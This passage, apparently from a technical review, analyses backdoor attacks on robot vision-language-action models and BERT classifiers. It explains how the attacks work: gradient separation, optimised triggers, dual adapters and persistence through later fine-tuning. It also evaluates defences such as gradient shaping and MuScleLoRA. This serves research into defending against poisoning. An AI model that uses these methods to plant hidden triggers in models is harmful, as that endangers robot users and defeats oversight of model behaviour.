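The text and tables disagree in several places. The text says BadVLA had a targeted success rate of 13.1% "and BadNet records 4.5%", but 4.5% is BadNet's clean success rate. BadNet's targeted rate is 0.8% in the main table and 0.0% in a later test of reworded instructions on the same suite. In that test, ATAAT's targeted success fell only from 83.5% to 79.4% when the instructions had a new sentence structure. Chen and colleagues credit "semantic anchoring", their name for the white-box method, for this small drop, although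 83.5% is the data-poisoning result.

The baseline results also differ between tables. In a test of whether the backdoor depends on context, a model labelled only "BadVLA" completed an ordinary bowl task 95.1% of the time and had a targeted success rate of 93.2%. The adapted version in the main table did far worse, even with white-box access. The adaptation, which the paper describes in little detail, may therefore have caused much of the baseline's failure.

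The poisoned models also do unusually well on ordinary tasks. They complete 88% to 90% of the long tasks, far more than the original OpenVLA's 53.7% and closer to the 94.5% that *VLA-Adapter* (2025) lists for OpenVLA-OFT, so Chen and colleagues may have used a different variant or an easier test.

The success rates are averages, according to the *Responsible NLP Checklist* from Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), which mentions a spread over several runs only for the cosine curves. The gaps between ATAAT and the baselines are probably too large to be due to chance, but differences of a few points among the ATAAT runs may be noise.

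### Orthogonal or aligned gradients

ATAAT aims for a cosine of zero, while P-Trojan searches for a trigger that makes the gradients point in the same direction. The one-step formula shows what each would gain. Suppose the benign gradient has length 1 and the backdoor gradient length 3, with a poisoning rate of 5%. In multiples of the step size, one step changes the backdoor loss as follows:

| Cosine | Mixed training | Later training on clean data only |
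|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | rises by 0.69 | rises by 1.2 |
| 0 | falls by 0.45 | no change |
| 0.4 | falls by 1.59 | falls by 1.2 |

When the benign and backdoor gradients are aligned, training on clean data also helps teach the backdoor, but when they are orthogonal, only the poisoned examples teach it. *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (2026) describes the extreme case of alignment, in which one task's gradient is a scaled copy of the other's, so there is no trade-off between the tasks.

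Aligned gradients would therefore be better for the attacker, but they are probably harder to get in a robot model. Because the error signals tend to oppose each other, the gradients would have a positive cosine only if the features also pointed in opposite directions, while a cosine of zero only requires unrelated features. ATAAT also penalises the absolute value of the cosine, so it pushes the cosine towards zero even when the gradients already agree. RIPPLe and PCGrad act only when the gradients conflict.

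A cosine of zero between two average gradients is also a weaker condition than the one *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) sets for protecting an old task while a network learns a new one. There, every update must be orthogonal to the gradient of each output on each old example, which for 100 examples and ten outputs means 1,000 directions.

For example, suppose the loss gradients on two triggered images are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their average is (1, 0). A benign gradient of (0, 1) is orthogonal to this average, so a step against it leaves the average backdoor loss unchanged to first order. But the step lowers the loss on the first image and raises it on the second, which strengthens the backdoor on the first and weakens it on the second.

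### Why a negative cosine may be a symptom

Opposed gradients can prevent a model from learning a backdoor, but a model that has failed to learn it for another reason will also have opposed gradients. Wherever training on the mixed loss converges and neither gradient is zero, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The multi-task literature calls such a point Pareto stationary. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) defines it as a point where some weighted average of the two gradients is zero, and no small change to the model's weights can reduce both losses there.

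This result doesn't depend on why the model failed to satisfy both objectives. Suppose the vision encoder can't detect the trigger, so the rest of the model can't tell poisoned images from clean ones. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the attacker's action. Each clean example produces a gradient of magnitude p that lowers the action's score, and each poisoned example produces one of magnitude 1−p that raises it. At a poisoning rate of 5%, these balance when p is 0.05, because 0.95 × 0.05 equals 0.05 × 0.95. The clean and poisoned gradients are then exactly opposed, but gradient projection can't fix the failure because its cause is the undetected trigger.

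The measured cosine was −0.4 rather than −1, which allows two interpretations.

In one, the measurement is accurate and the model's weights were still changing. Chen and colleagues write that "gradient cancellation" kept the model from converging, but two gradients with a cosine of −0.4 cancel very little. Their sum is at least about 92% as long as the longer one, whatever their relative lengths, so the weights would have kept changing. To first order, the benign loss would also have kept falling unless the backdoor gradient was more than 2.5 times as long as the benign one.

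In the other, the true gradients were closer to exactly opposed, and random differences between batches made them look less opposed. If 40% of the squared length of each measured gradient is signal and the rest is independent noise, two exactly opposed gradients have a measured cosine of about −0.4. The model would then have been near a stationary point, where any failure to satisfy both objectives produces opposed gradients.

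The length of the combined gradient would help to tell these cases apart. *GRAIN* (2026), a paper on conflict between groups of training examples, records both this length and the cosine between two groups' gradients. It counts a cancellation when the cosine is negative and the combined gradient is close to zero. Cancellations occurred in 43.2% of the steps in a failed run and 12.4% in a successful one. The share passed 50% late in the failed run and declined after about step 70 in the successful one. This supports a link between conflict and failed training, but a stalled run also produces a combined gradient near zero, so it is uncertain which causes the other.

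### Why conflict doesn't explain the collapse

Benign gradients that overwhelm the backdoor could explain suppression, but Chen and colleagues' baselines collapsed. In other runs, the backdoor failed while the ordinary skill survived:

| Training data | Suite | Clean success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | LIBERO-Spatial | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| ATAAT's visible trigger without the perturbation | LIBERO-10 | 88.1% | 3.2% |
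| ATAAT with a perturbation from ViT-B/16 | LIBERO-Spatial | 87.1% | 22.7% |
| ATAAT with a perturbation from ResNet-50 | LIBERO-Spatial | 89.0% | 14.2% |

The attacks in the first two rows, BadNet and ATAAT without its perturbation, both pair a visible patch with the attacker's action. Yet one model collapsed while the other completed 88.1% of its ordinary tasks, even though its suite has longer tasks that give errors more time to build up. Chen and colleagues attribute both failures to gradient interference and don't explain why the outcomes differ so much.

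ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 are image encoders trained on standard vision tasks, so a perturbation computed on them matches OpenVLA's encoder poorly. The paper doesn't report the cosine for either run, but any value would be a problem for its account. If the cosine was near −0.4, the policy kept its ordinary skill despite a conflict as strong as the one that supposedly destroyed that skill elsewhere. If it was near zero, removing the conflict was not enough to install the backdoor.

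The training losses also suggest that something else ruined the baselines. The benign model finished with a loss of 0.12, ATAAT with 0.15 and BadNet with 1.68. Consider the worst possible conflict, in which the model can't see the trigger at all. It can still give the attacker's action a 5% probability on every image. This adds

−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.20

to the loss, for a total of about 0.32. BadNet's final loss was five times as high. The calculation assumes that the reported figure is the ordinary mixed loss, in the log-probability form that the paper defines.

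The errors in the robot's movements lead to the same conclusion. The mean squared error was 0.028 for the benign model and 0.412 for BadNet. If each action value runs from −1 to 1, and a model that can't detect the trigger moves its prediction 5% of the way towards the attacker's action, the prediction shifts by at most 0.1. This adds about 0.01 to the squared error, so even a complete and permanent conflict should have had very little effect on the ordinary task.

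Chen and colleagues cite the high losses and errors as evidence of a fundamental optimisation failure rather than a mistake in the implementation. But a badly chosen step size or a faulty baseline would also produce high losses and errors. The robot's sluggish movement under BadNet and its jitter under the adapted BadVLA are consistent with any of these causes.

### Robot attacks without separated gradients

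Other attacks on robot models succeed without steps to separate the gradients. TabVLA and GoBA used ordinary mixed training. *SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack success rate of 93.2% on LIBERO with a poisoning rate below 2%, and a clean success rate of 95.3%. Its altered demonstrations look the same as successful ones, so the clean and poisoned labels may differ less than in attacks that make the robot carry out a different task.

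*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a white-box attack, INFUSE, that trains the same weights on the sum of the clean and poisoned losses. It freezes the parts of the model that users later change most, but does nothing to make the gradients orthogonal. After a user had fine-tuned the model on clean data, the attack still worked, and clean success averaged 95.0%, compared with 96.4% for a standard model. The clean fine-tuning could have repaired some earlier damage to the ordinary skill, so this result is stronger evidence that the backdoor persists than that installing it left the skill intact.

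Research on multi-task learning also gives mixed support to the idea that gradient conflict leads to poor performance. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) measured the share of task pairs whose gradients had a negative cosine in each pass through the data, and found that it did not correlate well with performance. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) found almost no correlation between the amount of conflict and how well a model generalises on a task.

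*ForkMerge* (2023) tested the link between gradient conflict and harm to a task over single training steps. Its experiments started an image network from the same weights partway through training, took one step on a target task and an auxiliary task together, and compared the result with training on the target task alone. Harm to the target task did not correlate strongly with conflict, and was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely. The paper suggests that conflict can act as regularisation, which reduces overfitting.

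These results are only partly relevant to failed backdoors because they mostly measure performance on new data. Chen and colleagues' baselines failed on the training data, where conflict is more likely to matter. *ForkMerge* acknowledges that a conflicting gradient can raise the training loss and slow convergence.

Researchers could test whether gradient conflict caused the BadNet run to collapse by repeating the run with gradient projection, keeping the labels, trigger, poisoning rate and step size the same so that only the conflict changes. If the clean skill returned, that would be strong evidence that conflict was the cause. ATAAT's perturbation is a less precise test because it changes the gradients but also makes poisoned images easier to recognise, which alone could help a model learn the backdoor.

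### Dependence on a similar encoder

The data-poisoning attack works well only if the public encoder resembles the victim's. The targeted success rate was 83.5% with CLIP and 81.4% with SigLIP, another encoder trained on images and text, but 22.7% with ViT-B/16 and 14.2% with ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues conclude that a shared way of relating images to language matters more than a shared architecture.

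The SigLIP result is a limited test of transfer because OpenVLA's own vision encoder combines SigLIP with another network, DINOv2, so the attacker was using something close to part of the victim's model. CLIP's slightly higher score is better evidence that the attack doesn't need an exact match. However, Chen and colleagues tested only OpenVLA as the victim, and they acknowledge that results might differ for models that combine vision and language differently.

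### Defences against ATAAT

The paper tests six defences against the white-box attack on a single task whose instruction mentions a red cup. Without a defence, targeted success on this task was 94.5%, well above the attack's 72.5% average on LIBERO-Spatial.

| Defence | Targeted success |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression of the camera image | 91.6% |
| Random noise added to the image | 87.9% |
| RoboGuard, a monitor that runs alongside the robot | 78.5% |
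| Neuron pruning | 73.4% |
| SafeVLA, safety training for robot models | 65.3% |
| Circuit Breakers | 45.2% |

Compression and noise had little effect, as expected when the trigger is a real object in the scene. Circuit Breakers, which interrupts unusual activity patterns inside the model, cut targeted success by more than half. Chen and colleagues explain that a backdoor stored in dormant neurons leaves a distinctive pattern when those neurons become active. So the separation that is supposed to prevent gradient conflict also makes the attack easier to detect.

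The pruning result is surprising, because removing the neurons that are barely active on clean data should remove most of a backdoor stored in those neurons. Chen and colleagues don't say which neurons they pruned or how many, so the 73.4% may reflect a mild or poorly targeted version of the defence. They also don't report clean success under any of the six defences, so it's unclear how much each one reduces the policy's normal performance.

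The paper adapted two older detection methods for robots and tested them against the data-poisoning attack, which had a targeted success rate of 83.5% without them. Activation clustering, which sorts the model's internal representations into two groups and treats one as suspicious, reduced that rate to 27.1%. STRIP, which overlays other images on the input and checks how much the predicted action varies, reduced it only to 76.2%.

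Both methods also flagged harmless behaviour. The table gives false-positive rates of 18.4% for clustering and 62.5% for STRIP, but the text reverses them. If the table is right, clustering is clearly the better defence, although wrongly flagging almost one benign sample in five would still disrupt a working robot. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to the natural variety of robot movements.

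### Persistence without a test

Chen and colleagues argue that their white-box backdoor should survive later fine-tuning because clean training mainly updates active neurons and leaves dormant ones alone, but they don't test this. Neurons that are dormant on one set of tasks may become useful for another, and the attack itself makes dormant neurons active when the trigger appears.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model on several tasks and measured how much each part changed, rather than looking for dormant neurons. The vision encoder, the language model and the layers connecting them changed 100 to 1,000 times less than parts such as the action head, which produces the movements. They put the backdoor in the stable parts.

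After clean fine-tuning on the LIBERO suites, INFUSE had an average attack score of 95.3%, compared with 31.7% for BadVLA and 7.8% for a BadNets-style attack. The score uses BadVLA's formula, so it doesn't measure targeted success.

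## Conflict or too little signal at a one per cent poisoning rate (November 2026)

Chen and colleagues attributed backdoor failures at a 5% poisoning rate to opposing benign and backdoor gradients. At 1%, a robot dataset may contain only five poisoned demonstrations, and a backdoor could fail simply because they provide too little training signal. Huang and colleagues treat these as separate problems and propose a remedy for each. In their experiments, making the trigger easier to learn helped far more than separating the gradients, although they omit one comparison that would show exactly how much each remedy contributed.

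### GoBA and BackdoorVLA with five poisoned demonstrations

The attacker adds an object to the scene and wants the robot to pick it up and put it in a fixed place, whatever the instruction. In LIBERO-Spatial, the object is a cup and it should end up on a plate. Five poisoned demonstrations replace five of the 500 clean ones. Huang and colleagues tried two earlier attacks under these conditions: GoBA, and BackdoorVLA-VT, the version of BackdoorVLA that uses both an object and a phrase as triggers. Each cell gives clean success and then targeted success, averaged over the four LIBERO suites:

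| Model (clean success without poisoning) | GoBA | BackdoorVLA-VT | Huang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (76.5%) | 69.1%, 7.7% | 68.4%, 10.6% | 72.2%, 75.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (97.1%) | 81.5%, 17.2% | 81.3%, 16.8% | 93.2%, 79.0% |
| π0 (94.2%) | 89.8%, 13.3% | 85.9%, 17.9% | 91.1%, 78.3% |
| π0.5 (96.9%) | 89.4%, 13.9% | 90.6%, 16.6% | 93.2%, 80.3% |

After the two earlier attacks, the models rarely completed the attacker's task but kept most of their ordinary skill, losing about nine points of clean success on average. This is suppression rather than collapse. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) presents GoBA as proof that sparse mislabelled demonstrations in a massive dataset can hijack a robot. However, GoBA's original tests used a poisoning rate of 10%, and the table shows much weaker results at 1%.

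The loss of ordinary skill was uneven. On the long tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's clean success rate was 58.2% after GoBA poisoning, compared with 94.5% for the unpoisoned model. Gradient conflict is unlikely to have caused this drop, because at a 1% poisoning rate and the average cosine that Huang and colleagues measured, a training step would raise the benign loss only if the backdoor gradient were more than 900 times as long as the benign one.

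The training set-up is a more likely cause. According to the paper's supplement, the OpenVLA-OFT baselines started from the original OpenVLA weights with untrained action layers, so they had to learn the ordinary tasks and the backdoor together. The new method started from a checkpoint that could already do the ordinary tasks. The main text is less clear and could mean that every attack started from that checkpoint. The figures for unpoisoned models come from published evaluations, which may have used different test conditions.

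### The stage at which the robot fails

On LIBERO-Spatial, Huang and colleagues recorded which steps of the attacker's task the robot completed: approaching, grasping, lifting and releasing the cup, and leaving it stable on the plate. Under all three attacks, the robot nearly always approached the cup. With BackdoorVLA-VT, the robot running OpenVLA-OFT released the cup in about 60% of episodes but placed it stably in only 14.8%. With GoBA, the same robot lifted the cup in at least 57% of episodes and finished the task in 7.6%.

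The robot had therefore learned to move towards the trigger object but not to complete the sequence. Five demonstrations cover few arrangements of the scene, and small errors build up over a long movement. If benign gradients had completely cancelled the backdoor, the robot should have ignored the cup and followed its instruction. Conflict could still have made the finer movements slower to learn.

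GoBA's result on the long tasks looks more like a backdoor that barely formed. OpenVLA-OFT failed its instructed task almost as often without the trigger (41.8% of episodes) as with it (43.4%).

Results for two other robot models in *AttackVLA* also suggest that a complicated target needs more examples. At a poisoning rate of 4%, TabVLA's single action succeeded 74% to 95% of the time on average on SpatialVLA and π0-fast, depending on the model and the type of trigger. BackdoorVLA's long action sequences averaged 52% and 48%. Both attacks used the same clean data and poisoning rate, but their poisoned labels differed, which could also have changed the angle between the gradients.

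### The measured conflict

Huang and colleagues measured the cosine between the benign and backdoor gradients in OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial. With ordinary mixed training of one shared adapter, the cosine was negative in 68% of the measurements and averaged −0.10. With their full method, it was negative in 38% and averaged +0.09.

The two objectives did conflict in the shared adapter, but less strongly than in the run where Chen and colleagues measured a cosine of about −0.4. At a 1% poisoning rate and a cosine of −0.10, the backdoor loss falls if the backdoor gradient is more than about 10 times as long as the benign one. At −0.4, the threshold is about 40 times. Neither paper reports the gradient lengths, so it is unclear whether the conflict was strong enough to stop the backdoor. Batch noise may also have made the conflict look weaker than it was.

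The paper doesn't specify whether the shared-adapter measurement used the original trigger or the improved one, so part of the change from −0.10 to +0.09 could come from the trigger.

A second measure, the interference rate, was 62% from the clean task to the backdoor and 56% in the other direction. The paper doesn't define this rate. Counting negative dot products between the two gradients over the same weights would give the same rate in both directions, because a small clean step raises the backdoor loss exactly when a small backdoor step raises the clean loss. The rate may instead measure the effect of full-sized steps, or use different weights for the two directions.

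### The remedies

The method needs white-box access. The attacker computes gradients through the model, chooses the losses and decides which examples update which weights.

The first remedy is a trigger that carries more signal. The attacker freezes the robot model and adjusts the appearance, size and position of a simulated object. The adjustments draw the model's attention to this object and away from the one in the instruction, and bring the model's predicted actions closer to those the attacker wants. The number of poisoned demonstrations stays the same, but the model should learn to link the trigger to the target movement more easily.

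The second remedy is a pair of adapters. Clean examples update one, C, and poisoned examples update the other, T. A layer with frozen weights W and bias b then computes

(I + T)((W + C)x + b)

where x is the input and I is the identity matrix. Both adapters affect every output, so separation doesn't remove all the interference. If the superscripts show which adapter a gradient belongs to, one small step of plain gradient descent changes the backdoor loss by

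ΔL_b ≈ −η[(1−ρ) g_c^C·g_b^C + ρ‖g_b^T‖²]

Clean steps can no longer undo the backdoor in T, but they can still harm it by changing C. Poisoned examples also no longer train C, so the backdoor loses the progress those updates would have made. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that two adapters will do much better than one.

Separate adapters may also strengthen the signal. Optimisers such as Adam divide each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. In a shared adapter, frequent clean gradients dominate that average. T receives gradients only from the rare poisoned examples, so it can take larger steps than their 1% share would suggest. Huang and colleagues used an optimiser of this type for the OpenVLA-OFT baselines. If they also used it for their own method, then switching from one adapter to two changes both the conflict and the signal.

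The third remedy corrects updates to T that would damage ordinary behaviour. It starts from the average of the clean and backdoor gradients over T's weights and finds the nearest direction that meets two conditions. To first order, a step must not raise the clean loss, and it must lower the backdoor loss by at least a set fraction of the reduction from following the backdoor gradient alone. PCGrad only removes conflicting components and sets no minimum for the backdoor's progress. If the two gradients are exactly opposed, no direction meets both conditions.

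After training, the attacker freezes both adapters and uses the clean and poisoned losses again to calibrate how strongly T responds to each internal feature. The attacker then merges everything into one set of weights.

### Gains from separating the gradients

The next table shows what each part adds on OpenVLA-OFT and LIBERO-Spatial. All four versions use the improved trigger.

| Training | Interference, clean to backdoor | Interference, backdoor to clean | Clean success | Targeted success |
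|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter | 62% | 56% | 89.2% | 68.8% |
| Separate adapters | 41% | 47% | 89.4% | 74.6% |
| Separate adapters and correction | 38% | 21% | 92.2% | 78.6% |
| Full method, with calibration | 34% | 18% | 95.2% | 86.4% |

Targeted success doesn't follow interference closely. Switching to separate adapters cuts clean-to-backdoor interference by 21 points and raises targeted success by 5.8 points. Adding the correction and calibration cuts interference by only 7 more points but raises targeted success by another 11.8. Calibration accounts for 7.8 of those 11.8 points, and it begins after the adapters have been trained, so it can't have prevented conflict during their training.

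The correction had its largest effect on the backdoor's interference with the clean task, which it cut from 47% to 21%. This fits the correction's purpose, and clean success rose by 2.8 points.

Huang and colleagues also replaced their correction with two versions of PCGrad, which removes conflict between gradients. The one-sided version raised clean success from 89.4% to 91.4% but lowered targeted success from 74.6% to 72.2%. With the symmetric version, clean success was 90.6% and targeted success was 73.4%. Removing conflict evidently protected the ordinary task without helping the backdoor.

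Small differences between these rates may be due to chance. Each rate comes from 500 episodes, so the difference between two rates around 70% has a standard error of nearly three points. The fall under PCGrad is within one standard error, and the 5.8-point gain from separate adapters is about two. The standard error also doesn't account for variation between training runs. Adding the two adapters' outputs instead of applying one adapter after the other gave a targeted success rate of 78.2%, so this design choice mattered about as much as the correction.

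### What the 68.8% configuration includes

BackdoorVLA-VT, the stronger baseline here, had a targeted success rate of 14.8%. The single-adapter version reached 68.8%, but unlike the baseline it used the fully improved trigger, which Huang and colleagues kept fixed in every test of the adapters.

The paper doesn't state whether this version kept the attention losses that the full method applies to poisoned examples during training. If it did, part of the 68.8% comes from that extra supervision. If it didn't, the supervision may have been added along with the separate adapters, in which case separation explains less of the 5.8-point gain. Either way, most of the improvement over the baseline came before the gradients were separated.

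The opposite test used the original trigger with separate adapters, the correction and calibration:

| Targeted success | One shared adapter | Full adapter method |
|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | Not reported | 20.4% |
| Improved trigger | 68.8% | 86.4% |

Improving the trigger while using the full adapter method raised targeted success by 66 points and left clean success at 95.2%. The full adapter method itself raised targeted success by 17.6 points when used with the improved trigger. Guiding the trigger's design by visual attention alone gave 59.4%, compared with 51.4% for the target actions alone and 39.6% for language attention alone.

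BackdoorVLA-VT's 14.8% can serve as a rough substitute for the missing figure. With it, the trigger contributes 54 to 66 points of the total gain of 71.6, and the adapter method contributes 5.6 to 17.6, depending on which remedy is added first. The substitute is rough because BackdoorVLA-VT also changes the instruction and, according to the supplement, started from different weights and trained for 2.5 times as many steps.

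These results suggest that the baselines failed mainly because they had too little backdoor signal, but the improved trigger may also reduce conflict by making the model's features for triggered and clean images less alike. Still, frequent interference didn't stop the single adapter from learning the backdoor fairly well, even though its clean-to-backdoor interference rate was 62%.

The poisoned demonstrations were still necessary, because an unpoisoned model never completed the attacker's task when the trigger was present. The paper doesn't specify which version of the trigger this test used. For an experiment on a real robot arm, Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 with two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones on each of four tasks. The robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 triggered trials, and its success rate on clean trials was 60.0%, compared with 62.5% for an unpoisoned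 model.

### Extra supervision in text classifiers

In text classifiers, a backdoor can fail at a 1% poisoning rate even when its labels don't contradict the ordinary task. *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) adds an extra loss to ten existing attacks. Lyu's doctoral thesis, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2025), includes the same experiments. The attacker controls the training, as in the robot study.

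The idea comes from findings about attention heads, the parts of a language model that set how much each word draws on the others. In a backdoored BERT model, the 1% of heads that concentrated most on the trigger gave it 89% of their attention on average, compared with 21% in an unpoisoned model. The thesis also reports that disabling the heads whose attention shifted to the trigger raised accuracy on triggered text by 22 to 32 percentage points, depending on the dataset, so the backdoor works partly through attention.

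For poisoned examples, the new loss rewards attention to the trigger:

L = L_clean + L_poisoned − (average attention to the trigger)

The average covers a random selection of heads in every layer. The attacker adds no poisoned examples, and the loss doesn't apply to clean text. The table shows targeted success for BERT on sentiment classification at a 1% poisoning rate, before and after adding this loss:

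| Trigger | Poisoned examples with false labels | Poisoned examples with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word (BadNets) | 99.9% → 100% | 21.8% → 100% |
| Inserted sentence | 99.8% → 100% | 57.6% → 100% |
| Sentence structure | 60.8% → 67.8% | 36.1% → 43.9% |
| Writing style | 60.9% → 74.2% | 38.4% → 49.1% |

Attacks with false labels did better than attacks with correct labels for all four triggers, which suggests that conflicting labels were not the main obstacle. The correctly labelled examples probably failed because they produced only a small gradient on the trigger, the reason Wan and colleagues gave in their work on instruction tuning. The attention loss supplies a gradient that doesn't depend on the classification error, and with it the rare-word attack succeeded every time. Clean accuracy in that test was 90.1% without the attention loss and 91.2% with it.

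The loss helped less when the trigger was a sentence structure or a writing style, probably because no single word carries such a trigger. It also helped less when applied to only one layer. In Lyu's tests of the rare-word trigger with correct labels, targeted success was between 27% and 81%, depending on the layer, compared with 100% when the loss covered all layers.

These experiments support the view that extra supervision can make up for a weak signal. They don't show how much of the robot result has the same cause, since a classifier only has to output one label, while the robot has to complete a sequence of movements. Lyu and colleagues report attention weights and success rates, but not the angle between the gradients.

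### An experiment that varies conflict and signal separately

A direct test would separately vary the clean examples' effect on the backdoor and the poisoned examples' contribution, which are the two terms of the one-step formula. Every run would start from the same clean checkpoint and use the original trigger, one shared adapter and the ordinary action loss.

To vary conflict, the researchers would split each benign gradient into the part that opposes the backdoor gradient and the rest. They would keep all, half or none of the opposing part and leave the poisoned examples' contribution unchanged. With an optimiser such as Adam, they would have to apply this correction to the final update, because the optimiser rescales the gradient and can bring the conflict back.

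They would vary the signal by using 5, 15 or 50 different poisoned demonstrations, weighted so that their total share of the loss stays at 1%. A separate set of runs could keep the same five demonstrations and increase their weight, which would show whether the model needs more varied demonstrations or only more training on those five.

If conflict is the main obstacle, removing the opposing part of the gradient should raise targeted success sharply, even with five demonstrations. If the main obstacle is too few demonstrations, success should stay low after the conflict is removed, but rise with 50 demonstrations even when the conflict remains. If both matter, the gain from removing conflict should depend on the number of demonstrations.

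Repeating the runs with the improved trigger would show how much of its benefit comes from reduced conflict. The researchers would need to measure the cosine between the two gradients and the length of each, using the same weights for every trigger. They would also need several training runs for each combination, because differences of a few points are close to the sampling error of the existing results.

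## Defences built on how the two gradients differ (2020–2026)

Defenders can use the same differences between benign and backdoor gradients that make a backdoor hard to learn. A poisoned example may produce a larger gradient than a clean one, or one that points in a different direction. Because training adds up the gradient steps, the finished weights may also contain traces of the backdoor. Some defences act on the gradients during training or use them to filter the data, while others start from the finished model.

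### Limiting each example's gradient

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) compared the average gradients of poisoned and clean examples in small networks that classify images of clothing. In one test, they laid a picture of a coat over a picture of a dress and kept the label "dress". The poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones, and the cosine between them was negative. In a network that had already learned the clean data, the cosine approached −1 as the coat became more visible.

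Another test added a backdoor by placing a white square in the corner of 1% of the images and labelling those images "coat". When a trained network continued training on this mixture, the early gradients differed in much the same way. The differences then shrank, and by the end the cosine was close to zero. Hong and colleagues conclude that the network learned the patch with little disturbance to its existing features. In this small network, any early conflict at most delayed the backdoor, even at a 1% poisoning rate.

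Their defence, gradient shaping, limits how much poisoned gradients can differ from clean ones. They implement it with DP-SGD, a training method designed to protect privacy. It shortens each example's gradient g to

g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

where C is the maximum length allowed, and then adds random noise. The defender doesn't need to know which examples are poisoned.

The one-step formula shows that shortening the gradients can stop a backdoor that conflicts with the ordinary task, but only slows one that doesn't. In the earlier example, with gradient lengths of 1 and 3, a cosine of −0.4 and a poisoning rate of 20%, the backdoor loss falls by 0.84 times the step size. If C is 1, the poisoned examples contribute 0.6 instead of 1.8, while the clean examples still contribute −0.96, so the backdoor loss rises by 0.36 times the step size. With a cosine of zero, the loss would still fall, but by 0.6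 times the step size instead of 1.8.

Hong and colleagues tested the defence on other kinds of poisoning, but not on the white-square backdoor. Against randomly flipped labels, it reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. It did not help against a stronger attack on overall accuracy, whose poisoned data was mostly thousands of copies of one image.

The defence did better against an attacker who adds a single poisoned example to make the model misclassify one chosen input. On shopping records, the attack's success rate fell from 46.6% to 9.3%, and the model lost less than 10% of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10 photographs, success fell from 50% to 21%, but accuracy fell by 48%. A setting with added noise gave about the same protection with a 15% loss of accuracy.

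When the attacker could add several poisoned examples, shortening the gradients left the success rate above 94% on the shopping records, though the attacker needed about five examples on average instead of one. Adding enough noise cut the success rate to 7.1%, but the model also lost three quarters of its accuracy. Hong and colleagues explain that the noise stays constant while the gradients shrink during training, so it eventually drowns out the useful signal. Backdoors also normally rely on many poisoned examples, so these results are probably a better guide to them than the single-example results.

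### Slowing the backdoor in language models

In *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider a defender who must train on poisoned data but also has about a hundred examples known to be clean. Their method, MuScleLoRA, is based on how quickly a model's output changes as its input changes, which they call frequency. A backdoor has a low frequency because it gives the same answer to every input that contains the trigger. An ordinary task has a higher frequency because similar sentences can need different labels.

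Neural networks tend to learn low-frequency rules first. This tendency would explain why they learn poisoned examples sooner than clean ones, which Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on, but not why the T5 model of Wan and colleagues learned its backdoor late.

MuScleLoRA combines three changes to training:

- Low-rank adapters limit the model's capacity to learn a second behaviour.
- Frequency scaling makes the ordinary task easier to learn. In one layer, the adapter computes Wx + B(s ⊙ Ax), where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and s is a list of fixed scale factors. If the correct output varies as sin(8x), for example, a network that receives u = 8x only has to learn the slower function sin(u).
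- Gradient alignment replaces most of the gradient from the untrusted data with its projection onto the gradient from the clean examples.

If g is the gradient from a batch of untrusted data and g_c the one from a clean batch, the aligned gradient is

g_a = (|g·g_c| / ‖g_c‖²) g_c

and the model follows (1−μ)g_a + μg. The share μ starts at zero and rises to at most 10%.

Suppose g_c = (1, 0), the backdoor gradient is (−0.4, 0.9) and 40% of the batch is poisoned. The mixed gradient is then (0.44, 0.36), and a step of size η lowers the backdoor loss by 0.148η. Alignment changes the gradient to (0.44, 0), which raises the backdoor loss by 0.176η. The aligned step would leave the backdoor unchanged if the two gradients were orthogonal, and would strengthen it if their cosine were positive, which P-Trojan is designed to achieve.

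Wu and colleagues tested BERT on film reviews (SST-2), hate speech (HSOL), spam (Lingspam) and news topics (AG News). The attacks used inserted words, an inserted sentence, a sentence structure and a writing style, all at a poisoning rate of 10%. These are averages over the four attacks:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, without → with the defence | Targeted success, without → with the defence |
|---|---|---|
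| SST-2 | 91.3% → 87.2% | 91.3% → 22.6% |
| HSOL | 93.1% → 86.2% | 91.2% → 12.8% |
| Lingspam | 99.4% → 93.0% | 70.2% → 1.4% |
| AG News | 92.6% → 87.4% | 84.6% → 6.5% |

The average attack success rate is 10.8% overall, which fits the paper's claim of a rate below 15%, but the rate is well above 15% on SST-2, where the writing-style attack still succeeded 33.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that a subtle trigger has a higher frequency, so the scaling may also help the model learn it. They tested the larger models only on SST-2, where attacks succeeded on average 20.0% of the time against GPT2-XL and 22.6% against Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They also report results for RoBERTa.

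Removing parts of the method shows how much depends on the combination. The table gives BERT's average targeted success:

| Training | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.3% | 84.6% |
| Gradient alignment alone | 86.8% | 88.8% |
| Adapters alone | 68.0% | 69.8% |
| Adapters and frequency scaling | 52.4% | 68.0% |
| Adapters and gradient alignment | 32.4% | 4.4% |
| All three | 22.6% | 6.5% |

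Alignment had little effect when the whole model was trainable, but a large effect when combined with adapters. This may be because the small share of untrusted gradient is enough to install the backdoor in a full model but not in an adapter. Frequency scaling then recovered some of the clean accuracy lost to the other two parts, about five points on SST-2 and two on AG News.

For the two larger models, μ stayed at zero throughout training, so the aligned gradient pointed along the clean gradient and the untrusted data affected only the size of each step. This amounts to training on the 128 clean examples with an unusual step size, so the natural comparison would be a model trained on those examples alone.

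### Filtering examples by spectral entropy

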